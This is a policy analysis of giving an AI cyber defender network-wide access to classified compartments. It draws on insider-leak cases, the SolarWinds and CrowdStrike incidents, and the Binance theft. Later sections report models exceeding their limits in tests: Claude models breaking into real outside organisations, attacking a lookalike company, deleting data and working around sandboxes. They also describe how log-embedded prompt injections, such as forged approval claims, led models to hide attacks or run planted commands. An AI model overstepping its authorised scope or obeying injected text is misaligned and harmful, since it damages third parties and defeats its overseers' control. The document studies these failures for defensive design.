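Wang and colleagues looked at attack steps for which all the known proof remained after the network records were removed. For these steps, the success rate of MiniMax-M3 fell from 62.5 to 40.6 percent without the network records, but all five GPT models found more of the evidence than they had with full logs. The researchers also describe an agent that, with full logs, found proof that a web server had created a suspicious file. Without the network records, the agent searched for a web log that was no longer available, although it had received a list of the available sources at the start. It never retrieved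 the proof, which was still in the endpoint records.

These tests divide logs by type, but a defender inside a compartment would have every type of log for its own machines and none for machines outside the compartment. No published test appears to divide an investigation that way. Researchers could build one from the same attacks by assigning each machine to a compartment, giving each compartment its own agent, and comparing the agents' combined findings with those of a single agent that reads all the logs.

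The result is hard to predict. With full logs, about 70 percent of the provable attack steps required at least two records to prove, so a defender with broad visibility would have an advantage if those records are often in different programs. But the records can easily come from the same machine. For example, one record may give the number of the process that created a file, and another may identify the software behind that number.

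Permission to read every log also doesn't guarantee that every record exists. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating attacks, lists reasons records go missing, including faulty filtering, limited collection, the removal of a USB drive and destruction by attackers. In one of its cases, a program copied a file from a shared folder, but the record of the program reading the file was missing. A network-wide defender could have the same gap as a local one.

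### Mythos and the classified systems

The only recent public example involving classified networks is a test of Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The test is not evidence about network-wide visibility, though it is easily mistaken for it. Two accounts of the test also differ on an important point.

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the test at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026. He said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to Gen. Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

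An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account on June 23 (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). According to the official, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the tests through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos so they can secure important software. The official said the model identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

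The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) describes the test as a red-team exercise and notes that nobody has claimed an outside intrusion. The official's version is the safer one to rely on, because it draws the distinction between finding a flaw and using it, while Warner was passing on what Rudd had told him. But the official is a single anonymous source, and important details remain undisclosed:

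- which systems the agencies tested, and how many
- how serious the flaws were, and whether anyone confirmed them by exploiting them
- whether Mythos had source code, passwords or network diagrams
- whether it read logs or other live data
- whether one copy worked across several compartments or the agencies ran it separately in each
- whether any defenders were watching, and what they noticed

Without these details, the test shows that an AI model can find weaknesses in classified systems quickly, but not that a defender needs to see across compartments. A software flaw is normally present in every copy of the same version. Suppose the update server in the theft example runs software that mistakenly lets any logged-in user open the file containing the server's password. Engineers could give a model the source code, or a copy of the software running in a laboratory with invented users. The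 model could find the mistake without seeing any real logins, and officials could then send the same fix to every program that uses the software.

The Next Web reports that in earlier evaluations Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD's source code is public, so looking for flaws in it requires no access to users' data. A model can also look for flaws without source code, by examining the finished software or probing a running copy, so we can't tell from the speed of the classified test what access Mythos had.

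Some weaknesses exist only in a particular installation, such as an old account that nobody closed or a firewall rule that accidentally connects two programs. A model needs the settings of the actual machines to find these, and it may need both programs' settings to find a route from Program A to Program B. The Australian red-team scenario depends on this kind of access. But the model doesn't need a month of everyone's logins and file transfers. A small team with access to both programs could run the model on the programs' settings every few months and delete its working notes afterwards.

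Source code can also be secret. A team writing software for a weapon would want any model that checks the code to run inside the team's own compartment. The model would lose little ability to detect flaws that lie entirely within that software, but it could miss a flaw that arises only when the software exchanges data with a system in another compartment.

If Warner's account is accurate, it strengthens the argument from speed, because an attacker with a model like Mythos could get through several programs before their defenders got access to each other's logs. To test whether pooling logs would solve that problem, the agencies would have to repeat the exercise with defenders on duty, once with each confined to a single program and once with a defender that could read every program's logs.

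## What happened when administrators and security tools had broad access

An AI defender that reads every program's logs would have wider access than almost any employee. The closest public evidence of how such access fails comes from administrators, analysts and security software. In four of the best-documented failures, insiders leaked information from classified US networks, and three others involve software on unclassified networks.

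### The move to wider sharing

The 9/11 Commission found that, before the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies had separate pieces of information about the plot but did not put them together. By March 2000, for example, the CIA knew that one future hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. It did not add either man to the government's watchlist until August 2001. In its 2004 final report, the commission criticised the need-to-know rule for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Supporters of giving an AI defender network-wide visibility make much the same criticism.

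The commission still wanted limits. It proposed databases that staff could search across agencies, with controls on each piece of data instead of on entry to the whole network. Agencies widened access faster than they built such controls, and an Army analyst exploited this in 2010.

The analyst, Chelsea Manning, was serving in Iraq and could read State Department cables from embassies around the world on SIPRNet, the military's Secret network. She used a free download program, Wget, to copy about 250,000 of them automatically, and sent them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. She also sent it about 480,000 military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan.

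The cables exposed people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. But Brig. Gen. Robert Carr, who led the Pentagon's review of the damage, testified in 2013 that he knew of nobody who had died because the files named them. After the leak, the State Department cut its cable database off from SIPRNet, so even analysts who needed the cables lost access to them.

Compartments would have made this leak much smaller. The analyst studied Iraqi militias and had no task that required cables from the embassy in Iceland, yet she leaked at least one. Someone who read 100 cables a day would need nearly seven years to read 250,000, so even a simple daily download limit could have stopped the copying, without software that inspected the cables' contents. After the leak, a 2011 executive order led agencies to monitor users on classified networks, but large leaks continued.

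| Insider | Job | What they took | How the leak came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | Army intelligence analyst | About 730,000 cables and military reports | Manning told a stranger online, who contacted the authorities |
| Edward Snowden, 2012–13 | NSA contractor | About 1.5 million documents, by the government's count | Newspapers published some of them |
| Joshua Schulte, 2016 | CIA programmer | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of files, including hacking tools | WikiLeaks announced that it had them |
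| Jack Teixeira, 2022–23 | Air National Guard computer technician | Text and photographs from intelligence reports | The photographs spread on social media |

In none of these cases did security monitoring raise the alarm first.

### An administrator with a believable excuse

Snowden was a systems administrator at the NSA's centre in Hawaii, where his job included moving large numbers of files between servers. The House Intelligence Committee found in 2016 that he began copying documents in bulk in July 2012. He used download tools that administrators needed for ordinary work, and wrote short scripts that fetched numbered web pages one after another. He then used his privileges to search other employees' personal drives.

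Snowden's copying set off no alert for abnormal traffic because his job involved transferring so much data. But another administrator noticed that his storage drive was unusually full and asked him about it. Snowden said he was downloading software patches, which was believable for someone in his job.

Some of this account is in dispute. Committee staff didn't interview Snowden or his co-workers, and relied partly on officials who had read reports of interviews with those co-workers. The Intercept's *Newly declassified House intel report on Snowden is rifled with obvious falsehoods* (2016) notes that much of the explanation of how he removed the files remains secret. According to emptywheel's *Working Thread*, a blogger's notes on the review, Snowden has said that he was moving files from Maryland to Hawaii when he used the download tool. The Durango Herald reported that investigators thought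 the agency should have caught him easily. Both views may be right, because his searches of colleagues' drives probably would have distinguished him from an honest administrator even though the amount of copying didn't.

Compartments slowed him down but did not stop him. The committee found that he asked several colleagues for their credentials to reach information he could not access from his own account. One colleague later lost a security clearance and resigned.

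In March 2013 Snowden took a job with another contractor, helping the NSA defend military networks, which gave him access to more documents. His new desk lacked the type of workstation he had been using to remove files, so he went back after hours to his old desk, in a building twenty minutes' drive away where he had no work. A defender that compared job assignments with logins at both buildings could have noticed this, while one that could see only one building's logins might not have. This is the best evidence from the four leaks for combining records from different places.

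The committee estimated that the leak had already cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars and would eventually cost billions. A Pentagon review identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of them related to military capabilities, but the details are secret. The leak also revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise the collection, and Congress ended it that year.

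### How the NSA tried to reduce privileged accounts

In September 2013 the NSA's technology chief, Lonny Anderson, described the agency's first security fixes, as reported in WGBH's *Officials* (2013). The NSA had moved its remaining USB ports into areas where two people must work together, and it planned to "remove anonymity" from the network so that it could watch what administrators did.

These measures were part of Secure the Net, a campaign of 40 initiatives. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress it had completed 34 of them. Auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General visited four sites and checked the seven initiatives on privileged access that they considered most important. They reported their findings in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016).

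| Initiative | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different privileges | Effective |
| Count administrators and remove privileges they don't need | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial, with server racks unlocked at three sites |
| Require a second login step for administrators | Partial, with some high-risk administrators left out |
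| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not effective |

The attempt to reduce privileged accounts failed partly because nobody knew how many there were. The NSA had tracked them in a manual spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. After the leak, it took privileges away from some users and made them reapply. This gave the agency a reliable count, but it reported the new count as a reduction, and the number then kept rising. The number of people allowed to use removable media followed a similar pattern. The old list had become corrupted in the months before the leak, everyone had to reapply, and the total grew throughout the following year. The government has redacted the figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the growth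 was large.

The NSA replied that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that no single measure could eliminate insider threats. It also told the Department of Defense Inspector General that policy changes such as "need to share versus need to know" had transformed how its systems had to work. The auditors accepted that the agency had reduced some of the risk, but faulted it for having no overall strategy or way to measure progress.

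An agency that hoped to replace human access with an AI defender could make the same mistake. It would need to count the existing privileged accounts before installing the defender and close them afterwards. Otherwise the defender would be one more privileged account, probably the most powerful.

### Warnings that went nowhere

Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The job gave him an account on a Top Secret network, where he could read intelligence reports unrelated to his work. For more than a year he posted their contents to a chat group on Discord. At first he typed out passages, and later he took printed pages home and photographed them.

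The documents revealed how much the United States knew about Russian plans in Ukraine and, according to Task & Purpose, strained relations with South Korea and Israel. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people and reassigned the group's mission to other units.

Letting technicians repair the network without letting them read what it carries would have prevented most of this leak. A technician can usually test a connection without opening an intelligence report. Monitoring printers would also have helped, since the Air Force's inspector general found that nobody at the unit controlled or checked print jobs.

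Colleagues saw Teixeira taking notes on classified material in September 2022, and his supervisors told him to stop. Over the following months, they again caught him reading intelligence unrelated to his job but did not properly report him to security officials. The inspector general concluded that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. A local AI defender that sent its alerts only to those supervisors might have achieved no more than his colleagues did. This supports sending some alerts to an analyst outside the program, even if the logs stay inside it.

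### The theft of the CIA's hacking tools

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a large collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) described the theft as the largest data loss in the agency's history and found serious failures in both data separation and monitoring.

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence kept hacking tools on a development network called DevLAN. The center had not compartmented most of its sensitive tools. Users shared administrator passwords, could access old data indefinitely, and faced no effective controls on removable media. A single employee could therefore copy the work of many teams.

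DevLAN also had no user activity monitoring and no reliable way to audit its servers, so the CIA didn't notice the theft for about a year and never determined how much it had lost. Investigators estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, so the CIA had to plan for the possible loss of files that the thief may never have touched.

The network was certified and accredited, and it met every agency requirement then in force. The CIA had secured its main office network earlier, but let the owners of specialised "mission systems" decide how far to police themselves. Regular security reviews of privileged users covered the main network but not people with similar power over the mission systems. Secret programs also have good reasons to run their own networks, and they could develop the same gap if no outsider checks that their monitoring works.

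A jury convicted Schulte of the theft in 2022. According to prosecutors, managers had taken away his administrator rights after a dispute at work, but he had kept an administrator session open. He used it to restore his privileges, copy the backups and return the system to its earlier state, and then deleted log files. The evidence would have been preserved if a copy of each log entry had gone to a store that DevLAN's administrators couldn't alter. The Department of Defense's guide requires this separation of duties for special access programs.

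Limited evidence suggests that stronger protection inside the network helped. DevLAN held a "Gold" folder with the final versions of the tools. The investigators judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have it, because the folder was better protected, its size of several terabytes made it harder to copy, and WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when newer and easier ones were in the folder. The folder's size alone might explain why the thief left it behind, so what he could reach elsewhere is stronger evidence for compartments.

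The investigators recommended dividing "knowledge, tools, and people", enforcing strict need-to-know for hacking tools, and monitoring the network. Monitoring is compatible with these divisions, because a monitor confined to DevLAN could have recorded the copying without access to any other CIA network. The CIA also found that poor communication between its medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence staff had sometimes prevented it from connecting warning signs about employees. Fixing this requires someone to combine information from several places, but the information is about a person's conduct and needn't include the secrets of every program.

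In *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a *Washington Post* report that the leak of the tools caused the CIA to shut down some operations and alerted foreign adversaries to its techniques.

### Network-management software as the way in

The government had trusted all four insiders with access. Software that monitors a network needs similar trust, and it can give an outsider the same opportunities.

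SolarWinds sells a program called Orion that checks whether the machines on a network are working. To do this, Orion connects to many of them, and customers often gave it administrator credentials. In 2020, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion and added hidden code to its updates. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and about 18,000 customers installed them.

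The code waited up to two weeks before contacting the hackers, which made its activity harder to trace to the update. The hackers then chose which victims to pursue. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as targets, fewer than one in 150 of the customers who had installed the code. The hackers read email at some of these organizations.

Having separate copies of SolarWinds' Orion didn't protect the agencies from this common-cause failure, because every copy received the same compromised update. Attestation wouldn't have exposed the problem either, since customers were running exactly the version SolarWinds had approved.

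Broad monitoring didn't find the intrusion. The federal government's detection system, EINSTEIN, monitored traffic entering and leaving civilian agencies, but mostly checked for known threats. The security company FireEye discovered the hackers in December 2020 while investigating an attack on itself. One early clue was an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account, which the company could see in its own records.

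A simple form of separation worked better. The government's cyber security agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that a firewall blocking Orion's outgoing internet connections would have neutralised the code, and that some victims' firewalls had done so. Classified networks normally have no direct internet connection, so this version of the attack would probably have failed there. An intruder who expected that could write code that acted without outside instructions, but would still need a way to get data out in order to steal it.

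### A faulty update

The security company CrowdStrike had similarly broad access to its customers' machines, and in July 2024 it caused great damage with no attacker involved. Its Falcon software looks for intruders from inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe other programs closely but where an error can stop the entire machine.

On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules for Falcon. One rule needed the value of a 21st field, but the software supplied only 20 values. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had missed the mismatch, and earlier rules had never used the last field.

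The company withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the rules had crashed about 8.5 million machines by then. Many crashed at every restart and couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

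No secrets leaked, and restricting what Falcon could read would not have helped. The danger came from Falcon's power over the machines and from sending them the rules simultaneously. Customers could delay new versions of the software, but not the rules. The outage also casts some doubt on the undo functions planned for AI defenders, such as Project Griffin's, because a command to reverse a mistake is useless if the machine can't receive it.

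A staged release would have limited the damage. Suppose ten secret programs received each update one at a time, two hours apart. The first program's machines would have crashed within minutes, and staff could have stopped the update before it reached the other nine. But the last program would wait 18 hours for protection against a new attack, so officials might allow a quicker schedule for changes that can't crash a machine.

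### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance identified three steps in the attack: a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool, and the use of one of Binance's own internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

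A cyber security expert said the Binance theft exposed the risk from a company's own AI tools, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Binance later rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

The lesson for AI defenders depends on whose privileges the tool used. If it could do only what the affected engineers could, it may have saved the hackers time without giving them new access. If it had wider privileges, it was a confused deputy, and limiting it to each user's permissions would have reduced the harm. Either way, hackers who control a tool like this can ask it where valuable systems are and how they work instead of searching for this information. A network-wide defender would be far more useful for this, because mapping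 the network is part of its job. Hackers might also get the same help through prompt injection, without stolen credentials.

Cryptocurrency transfers resemble leaks because the victim usually can't reverse them. Within days the hackers had made thousands of transactions to disguise the money, and the FBI was asking other companies to block it. An alert after the transfer could help investigators follow the funds, but only a control that acted beforehand could have kept them at Binance. One option is a limit on large withdrawals that neither engineers nor their tools can change.

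### Thefts that nobody hears about

These cases can't show how often broad access fails, because failures become public far more easily than successes. Leaks can lead to news coverage, trials, and the forced release of government documents. Prosecutors introduced part of the Vault 7 review as evidence in court, and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained it from the Department of Justice, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. The inspector general's audit of the NSA became public after *The New York Times* requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Motherboard.

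When monitoring stops an intruder, an agency has good reasons not to announce it, since that would tell other intruders what the defenders can see. The State Department's discovery of the 2023 email theft is a rare exception, and even that became public because the hackers had already succeeded. Companies do advertise their successes, but usually as totals that outsiders can't check. The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* reports one such figure, published before hackers took $6.3 billion from the exchange itself. The two amounts can't be compared, because the first covers scams and phishing aimed at customers.

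Suppose a network-wide defender quietly stops 19 thefts, each from a single program, and then an intruder takes over the defender and steals from every program. The public hears only about the last theft. The defender was still worth having if that theft did less harm than the other 19 would have done, but only the agency has the information to compare them. The public doesn't hear about the successes of compartments either, because nobody reports the documents that an insider tried to open and couldn't.

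Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many people had broad access. The four insiders leaked over 14 years, from 2010 to 2023. If 20,000 people had comparable access throughout, that is one known leak per 70,000 person-years of access, or one per 7,000 if only 2,000 people did. The actual number of people is unknown, and the government redacted the NSA's figures, among others.

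The public record probably also leaves out some of the worst failures. The four leaks became known because the insiders talked about them or the material appeared in public, while a spy would try to keep a theft secret. The CIA's investigators wrote that if the thief had taken the tools for a foreign state and nobody had published them, the agency might still not have known about the loss. They said the same was true of the vast majority of the data on its mission systems.

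## Whether an AI defender can be turned or exceed its orders

To misuse a network-management tool such as SolarWinds' Orion, an intruder has to steal its credentials or tamper with its software. An AI defender is easier to misuse because intruders write part of what it has to read. Anyone who attempts a login chooses the username that goes into the identity log. A web request leaves an address and a description of the browser, and a program may copy a malformed request into an error message. Any of these records can carry a prompt injection, and the defender can't avoid the risk by ignoring text from attackers, because that text is often evidence of the attack.

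Ordinary software can have similar flaws. In 2021 researchers found that attackers could make Log4j, a widely used logging program, run their code by getting it to record certain text. Its developers fixed the flaw by changing how the program handled that text. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models, and OpenAI has acknowledged there may never be a complete one, according to The Decoder.

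A classified network with no internet connection gives outsiders fewer ways to write in its logs. But the intruder in the theft example already has a password from Program A and can try to log in to any machine the account can reach. Each failed attempt can leave text of the intruder's choosing in that machine's log. Suppliers' software and imported files can also carry text into the network. If a defender covers only Program A, text planted there can affect only its work in that program. The same text might make a network-wide defender overlook an intrusion in Program B or disclose something from Program C.

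### Log entries that hide an attack

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether attackers could hide an attack by adding a message to the log entry that recorded it. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, three jobs: classifying entries as harmless or malicious, summarising them, and recommending a response. In each test the model read 80 harmless entries and 120 attack entries, and every attack entry carried a message to the model. The researchers ran 48 tests, one for each combination of the three jobs, four kinds of message and four levels of protection.

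Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless, and messages disguised as encoded text failed at every job. Messages worked much better when they falsely claimed that a senior member of the security team had cleared the entry, or when they imitated the log's formatting so that a forged verdict looked official. The table shows the success rate of the most effective kind of message for each job.

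| Protection | Sorting entries | Writing summaries | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Log text marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking, plus a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The margins of error are about seven to nine percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Averaged over all four kinds of message, the success rate fell from 26.6 percent with no protection to 11.8 percent with fixed answers. That average includes the two kinds that hardly ever worked, and for the other two the rate fell from about 50 percent to 24 percent.

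The bottom row matters for the fixed-format alerts that local defenders could send to a central analyst, because an attacker can still influence which option the local defender selects. Summaries are harder to check because most of the misleading ones left the attack out or played it down, and few called it harmless outright. Software that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

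These figures are weak evidence of how often a current defender would fail. The researchers tested one small model on logs they generated themselves. The model also saw each entry alone, while a defender that compares records might notice one that contradicts the rest. On the other hand, a patient intruder might adjust messages after seeing the model's answers, which the attackers in this test couldn't do.

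The researchers also built a simple simulator from earlier studies of prompt injection. It predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92 percent of the time when the model sorted entries without protection, but the real model never followed one. Results in this field can go out of date within a few years, and these may too.

### Agents that can run commands

The model in those tests could only write text. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models that could also try to run commands on a cloud computing system. He planted 32 attacks in realistic logs, error reports and build records, and added ten harmless files for comparison. Each model worked through every file five times under each of three sets of orders, for 160 attack trials per set. The test software intercepted the commands before they could do any harm.

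The first three columns show trials in which the model had orders to investigate and fix problems. The last column shows trials in which it had orders only to investigate and report.

| Model | Issued the attacker's exact command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless files | Issued the attacker's exact command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
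| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0.0% |

Llama 3.3 70B issued the attacker's command in 86.2 percent of trials. That figure is not a good measure of the general danger of letting AI read logs, because the model dates from 2024 and rates across the eight models go as low as zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never issued the attacker's command, still devised a dangerous command of its own in about a fifth of trials after reading the planted text.

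Recognising an attack didn't always stop a model from acting on it. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out the planted text in 80 percent of trials but still issued a dangerous command in 15.6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes removed the part of an instruction that looked malicious and then tried to carry out the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

Commercial prompt-injection filters hardly helped. Of the 32 attacks, Google's filter caught none, while Microsoft's and an open-source filter caught one each. Amazon's doesn't inspect the results that an agent's tools return. The filters did recognise the same instructions when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Log entries are full of technical commands and references to procedures, so a malicious command looks normal there.

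Some of the harmless files described repairs that staff had already finished. Llama issued dangerous commands for 44 percent of all the harmless files. An agent that repeats old repairs because it has read about them could damage a network that no attacker has entered.

Telling the models to report and not fix anything brought the attackers' success close to zero for every model except Llama. Shah recommends also removing the tools that make changes, because an agent with read-only access can't change the network, whatever it has read. If an agent needs to make changes, he would have a person confirm each one. He also notes that his test agents could issue any command, so his results are an upper limit for agents with narrower tools.

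### Results for newer models

By late 2026 the leading models were much harder to deceive. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that agents read while coding, operating a computer or using other tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attackers given 15 attempts at each task succeeded at least once 8.5 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The Decoder reports that the figure after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and that no attack succeeded in 129 tests of its browser agent. Each company published its own results, so the gap between 8.5 and 2.0 percent doesn't reliably rank the two models. Anthropic later described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to that point on an external benchmark of this kind.

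These tests are only indirect evidence about security logs, and their results depend on who attacks. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) describes a commissioned test in which no injection succeeded against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Heaton reports that a researcher then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of attempts. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

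An attacker's chance of success also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, attackers would have reached 78.6 percent after about eight attempts. So attacks probably fail almost every time on some tasks and succeed quickly on others, which makes an average a poor guide to any particular defender.

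Making 200 attempts on a classified network would be risky for an intruder, because each failure leaves another strange log entry that a simple text search could find. But an intruder with a copy of the same model could test messages elsewhere and plant only the one that worked. Keeping the model's identity secret would make this harder, though attacks that work on one model often work on others.

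### The Friendly Fire demonstration

The AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, argues that better models won't solve the problem. In July 2026 two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, published a demonstration called Friendly Fire. In the tests described in the institute's *Exploit Brief*, they asked Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to check an open-source software library for security problems. The researchers had planted misleading material in the library, and it led both agents to run a hostile program as part of the check. The agents were using settings in which a second AI model, not a person, approves most commands.

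Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, the two newer Claude models detected something wrong with the files but ran the program anyway. Some models in Shah's tests had similarly detected an attack without stopping.

The demonstration also weakens the argument that using AI to look for software flaws is safer than using it to monitor a network. A model can look for flaws without seeing anyone's logins or file transfers, but source code can contain hostile text just as logs can, and reviewers often run the software they are checking.

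From this, the AI Now Institute concludes that AI agents are "not fit for purpose" in national security and other areas where failure is dangerous. It advises against letting an agent read untrusted data if any of these is true:

- the agent can run code of its choice
- the agent can reach security-critical systems
- its output goes into an automated process that doesn't check it
- people use its output to make security decisions

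The last condition rules out even a defender that can only read logs and send alerts. The institute also doubts that human approval would help much. People who must approve one request after another tend to stop examining them, and if they examined every one, the agent would save little time.

The usual reply is that security shouldn't depend on the model at all. In the article *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos makes this argument about a separate case, in which an OpenAI test agent escaped from a sandbox and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar calls the incident a failure of containment and argues that long-established security measures still decide the outcome. *The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026), a blog post about Codex, similarly argues that the agent's default limits would have blocked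 the attack in the demonstration.

On this view, operators should assume that somebody will eventually deceive the agent and give it little that could be misused. An agent that reviews code could work on a copy of the software, inside a sandbox with no network connection and no stored passwords. A hostile program running there would find few secrets and have no obvious way to send them out. In the SolarWinds attack, firewalls that blocked Orion's outgoing connections protected some customers in the same way.

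The AI Now Institute answers that sandboxes have flaws too, citing two in Claude Code's sandbox that became public in 2026. The Hugging Face incident supports this. But Friendly Fire didn't include an attempt to escape a sandbox, gain higher privileges or move to another machine. It also didn't test agents reading security logs, or agents that could read files but run nothing. It reports that the attack worked "numerous times" but gives no success rate.

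The demonstration is therefore good evidence against letting an agent run commands on a valuable machine while it examines untrusted code, but much weaker evidence that no outside limits could make an agent safe enough. The institute's argument is stronger for agents that inform human decisions, because a sandbox can't stop a deceived model from giving a wrong answer.

### Breaking in without an attacker

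An AI agent can also exceed its orders without being deceived. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident.

In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

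- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with almost the same name as its invented target. It attacked that company in four separate runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
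- **An internal research model** broke into an outside system but stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task. The command for stopping didn't work, and the model went on to break into an outside party's machine.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only about 1 percent of the time.

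Written instructions helped, but their effect faded. The researchers replayed moments just before Mythos 5 did something harmful and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came right before its next step, but 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Opus 4.7 stopped every time it received an explicit note that it had no right to enter the real company's system.

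In a related case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had allowed internet access in its tests deliberately, not through a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

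Newer models do better, though not perfectly. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, against 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation may overstate the danger, because an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour and because models that believed they were in a simulation were right. In November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a further improvement in controlled tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra tried to work around warnings such as "access denied" in 19 percent of test runs, down from 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of those situations were low-stakes, but in simulated engineering work Astra occasionally used privileged access without clear approval.

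### What the incidents imply for action rights

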